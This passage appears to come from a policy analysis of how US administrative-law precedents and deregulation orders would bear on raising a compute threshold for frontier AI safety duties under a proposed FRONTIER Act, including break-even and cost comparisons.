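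Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would leave the Under Secretary only the narrow and middle packages, and undoing a move from 10^26 to 10^27 might take an act of Congress. OMB advises agencies to consider more research before acting when the uncertainty could change the conclusion, especially if a mistake would be hard to undo. Keeping 10^26 for one more two-year review would cost about $9.5 million if the risk turned out to be small. Raising the cutoff by mistake would cost $6.4 million a year until Congress acted, and much more if accidents were larger than $1.65 billion. Waiting is reasonable if the agency uses those two years to test models between 10^26 and 10^27.

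### What courts require

Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, although they do not enforce Circular A-4 itself. Three cases show how a poor comparison of alternatives can lead a court to set a rule aside.

In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. By 1981 its road safety agency expected carmakers to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, most of which drivers could detach and leave off. The agency concluded that the requirement might save few lives and rescinded it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it never considered requiring airbags alone. The justices were unanimous on that point.

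*State Farm* is the closest precedent for raising the cutoff under section 3(f), since it also concerned an agency removing a safety duty. Suppose Commerce found that the duties achieved nothing for models just above 10^26 and raised the cutoff to 10^27. If it ignored the obvious option of 3 × 10^26, a challenger would have a strong case. The Court did not require agencies to study every conceivable alternative, so Commerce would not have to analyse all 81 packages.

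In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate them if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and the agency had decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. It had estimated costs of $9.6 billion a year, against $4 million to $6 million in measurable benefits from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves and tens of billions in side benefits, mainly from less soot. The majority did not require the agency to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage, which leaves room for a break-even analysis when the benefits are hard to price.

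In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule because of flaws in its economic analysis. The rule required companies to include in their voting materials the board candidates nominated by shareholders who had held at least 3% of the votes for three years. The court found that the Commission had relied on weak evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance, and had failed either to estimate some costs or to explain why it couldn't. In estimating the benefits, the Commission had also assumed that shareholders would use the rule often, but in estimating the costs it had assumed they would use it rarely.

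A frontier AI analysis would repeat that last mistake if it used one baseline for costs and another for benefits. But *Business Roundtable* would not apply automatically, because the Commission had a specific statutory duty to consider effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Section 3(f) lists its own factors, including the effect on the companies concerned, and a court would probably hold Commerce to them.

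*Legal Requirements for Early Public Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (Holman 2020) cites a 1998 court decision that sent back the Commerce Department's quota on Atlantic shark fishing because the department had not assessed less burdensome options. That case arose under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, so it would matter less for a frontier rule that affected few small developers.

### How the deregulation order treats a higher threshold

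Under Executive Order 14192, the source of the ten-for-one rule, raising the cutoff can count as a deregulatory action, while adding a duty would not. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192, Titled "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation"* (Clark, 2025), issued by OIRA's acting administrator, defines a deregulatory action as a final action with total costs below zero. In the example, raising the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^27 would save six developers $6 million a year, so it would qualify. Commerce could use it as one of the ten actions it needs to offset a new regulation, and could count the $6 million against that regulation's cost.

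That calculation offsets regulatory costs against cost savings and does not appear to count lost protection. In the concentrated account, the increase would count as a saving of $6 million a year, even though it gives up $12.4 million a year in harm prevention and so leaves the country $6.4 million a year worse off. But Clark also reminds agencies that Executive Order 12866 still applies to deregulation. Commerce would have to weigh the lost protection under that order and conclude that the increase was worthwhile.

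A rule that added duties would be harder to issue because, from fiscal year 2026, the White House order has OMB's director set each agency a yearly limit on new regulatory costs. A rule can exceed that limit only if the law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing. Commerce's minimum requirements for safety frameworks would probably qualify as required by law, because the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for them.

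The order also exempts national security regulations, but Clark's guidance limits this to rules whose primary direct benefit is national security and for which OIRA and the agency agree there is good cause to skip public notice and comment. A frontier AI rule that went through months of public comment would almost certainly fail the second condition.

Memorandum M-25-36 speeds up deregulation further. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, OMB issued it on 21 October 2025, and it lacks the force of law but will probably influence agencies strongly. OIRA will normally review a deregulatory action that rests on a factual record within 28 days instead of the usual 90, though it may take longer if the action is technically complex. The memorandum also lets agencies presume that deregulation does not require separate consultation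 with state governments. That presumption is a poor fit for a higher AI cutoff because the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, and state officials may be best placed to say whether any law still covers the models that the higher cutoff would exempt.

OIRA encourages agencies to count the "liberty benefits" of deregulation, in dollars where possible and otherwise in words. An agency can use a break-even calculation to test whether these benefits would justify an option. In the example, raising the threshold to 10^27 has a net cost of $6.4 million a year after counting compliance savings. To justify the increase, freedom from the duties would have to be worth more than $1 million a year to each of the six developers, on top of the money they save.

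The memorandum also suggests that few recorded violations can show that a rule was unnecessary. This is weak evidence when the rule is meant to prevent rare disasters, because few violations may mean that developers are complying with it. A record without accidents is hardly more informative. If the rule halves the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of five years without one is 95% with the rule and 90% without it.

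In the memorandum, OIRA acknowledges that courts review deregulation under the same "arbitrary and capricious" test as regulation, and tells agencies to quantify costs and benefits where they can. If Commerce raised the cutoff after a 28-day review without comparing 3 × 10^26 as an alternative, it would meet the memorandum's timetable but still be open to the argument that defeated the government in *State Farm*.
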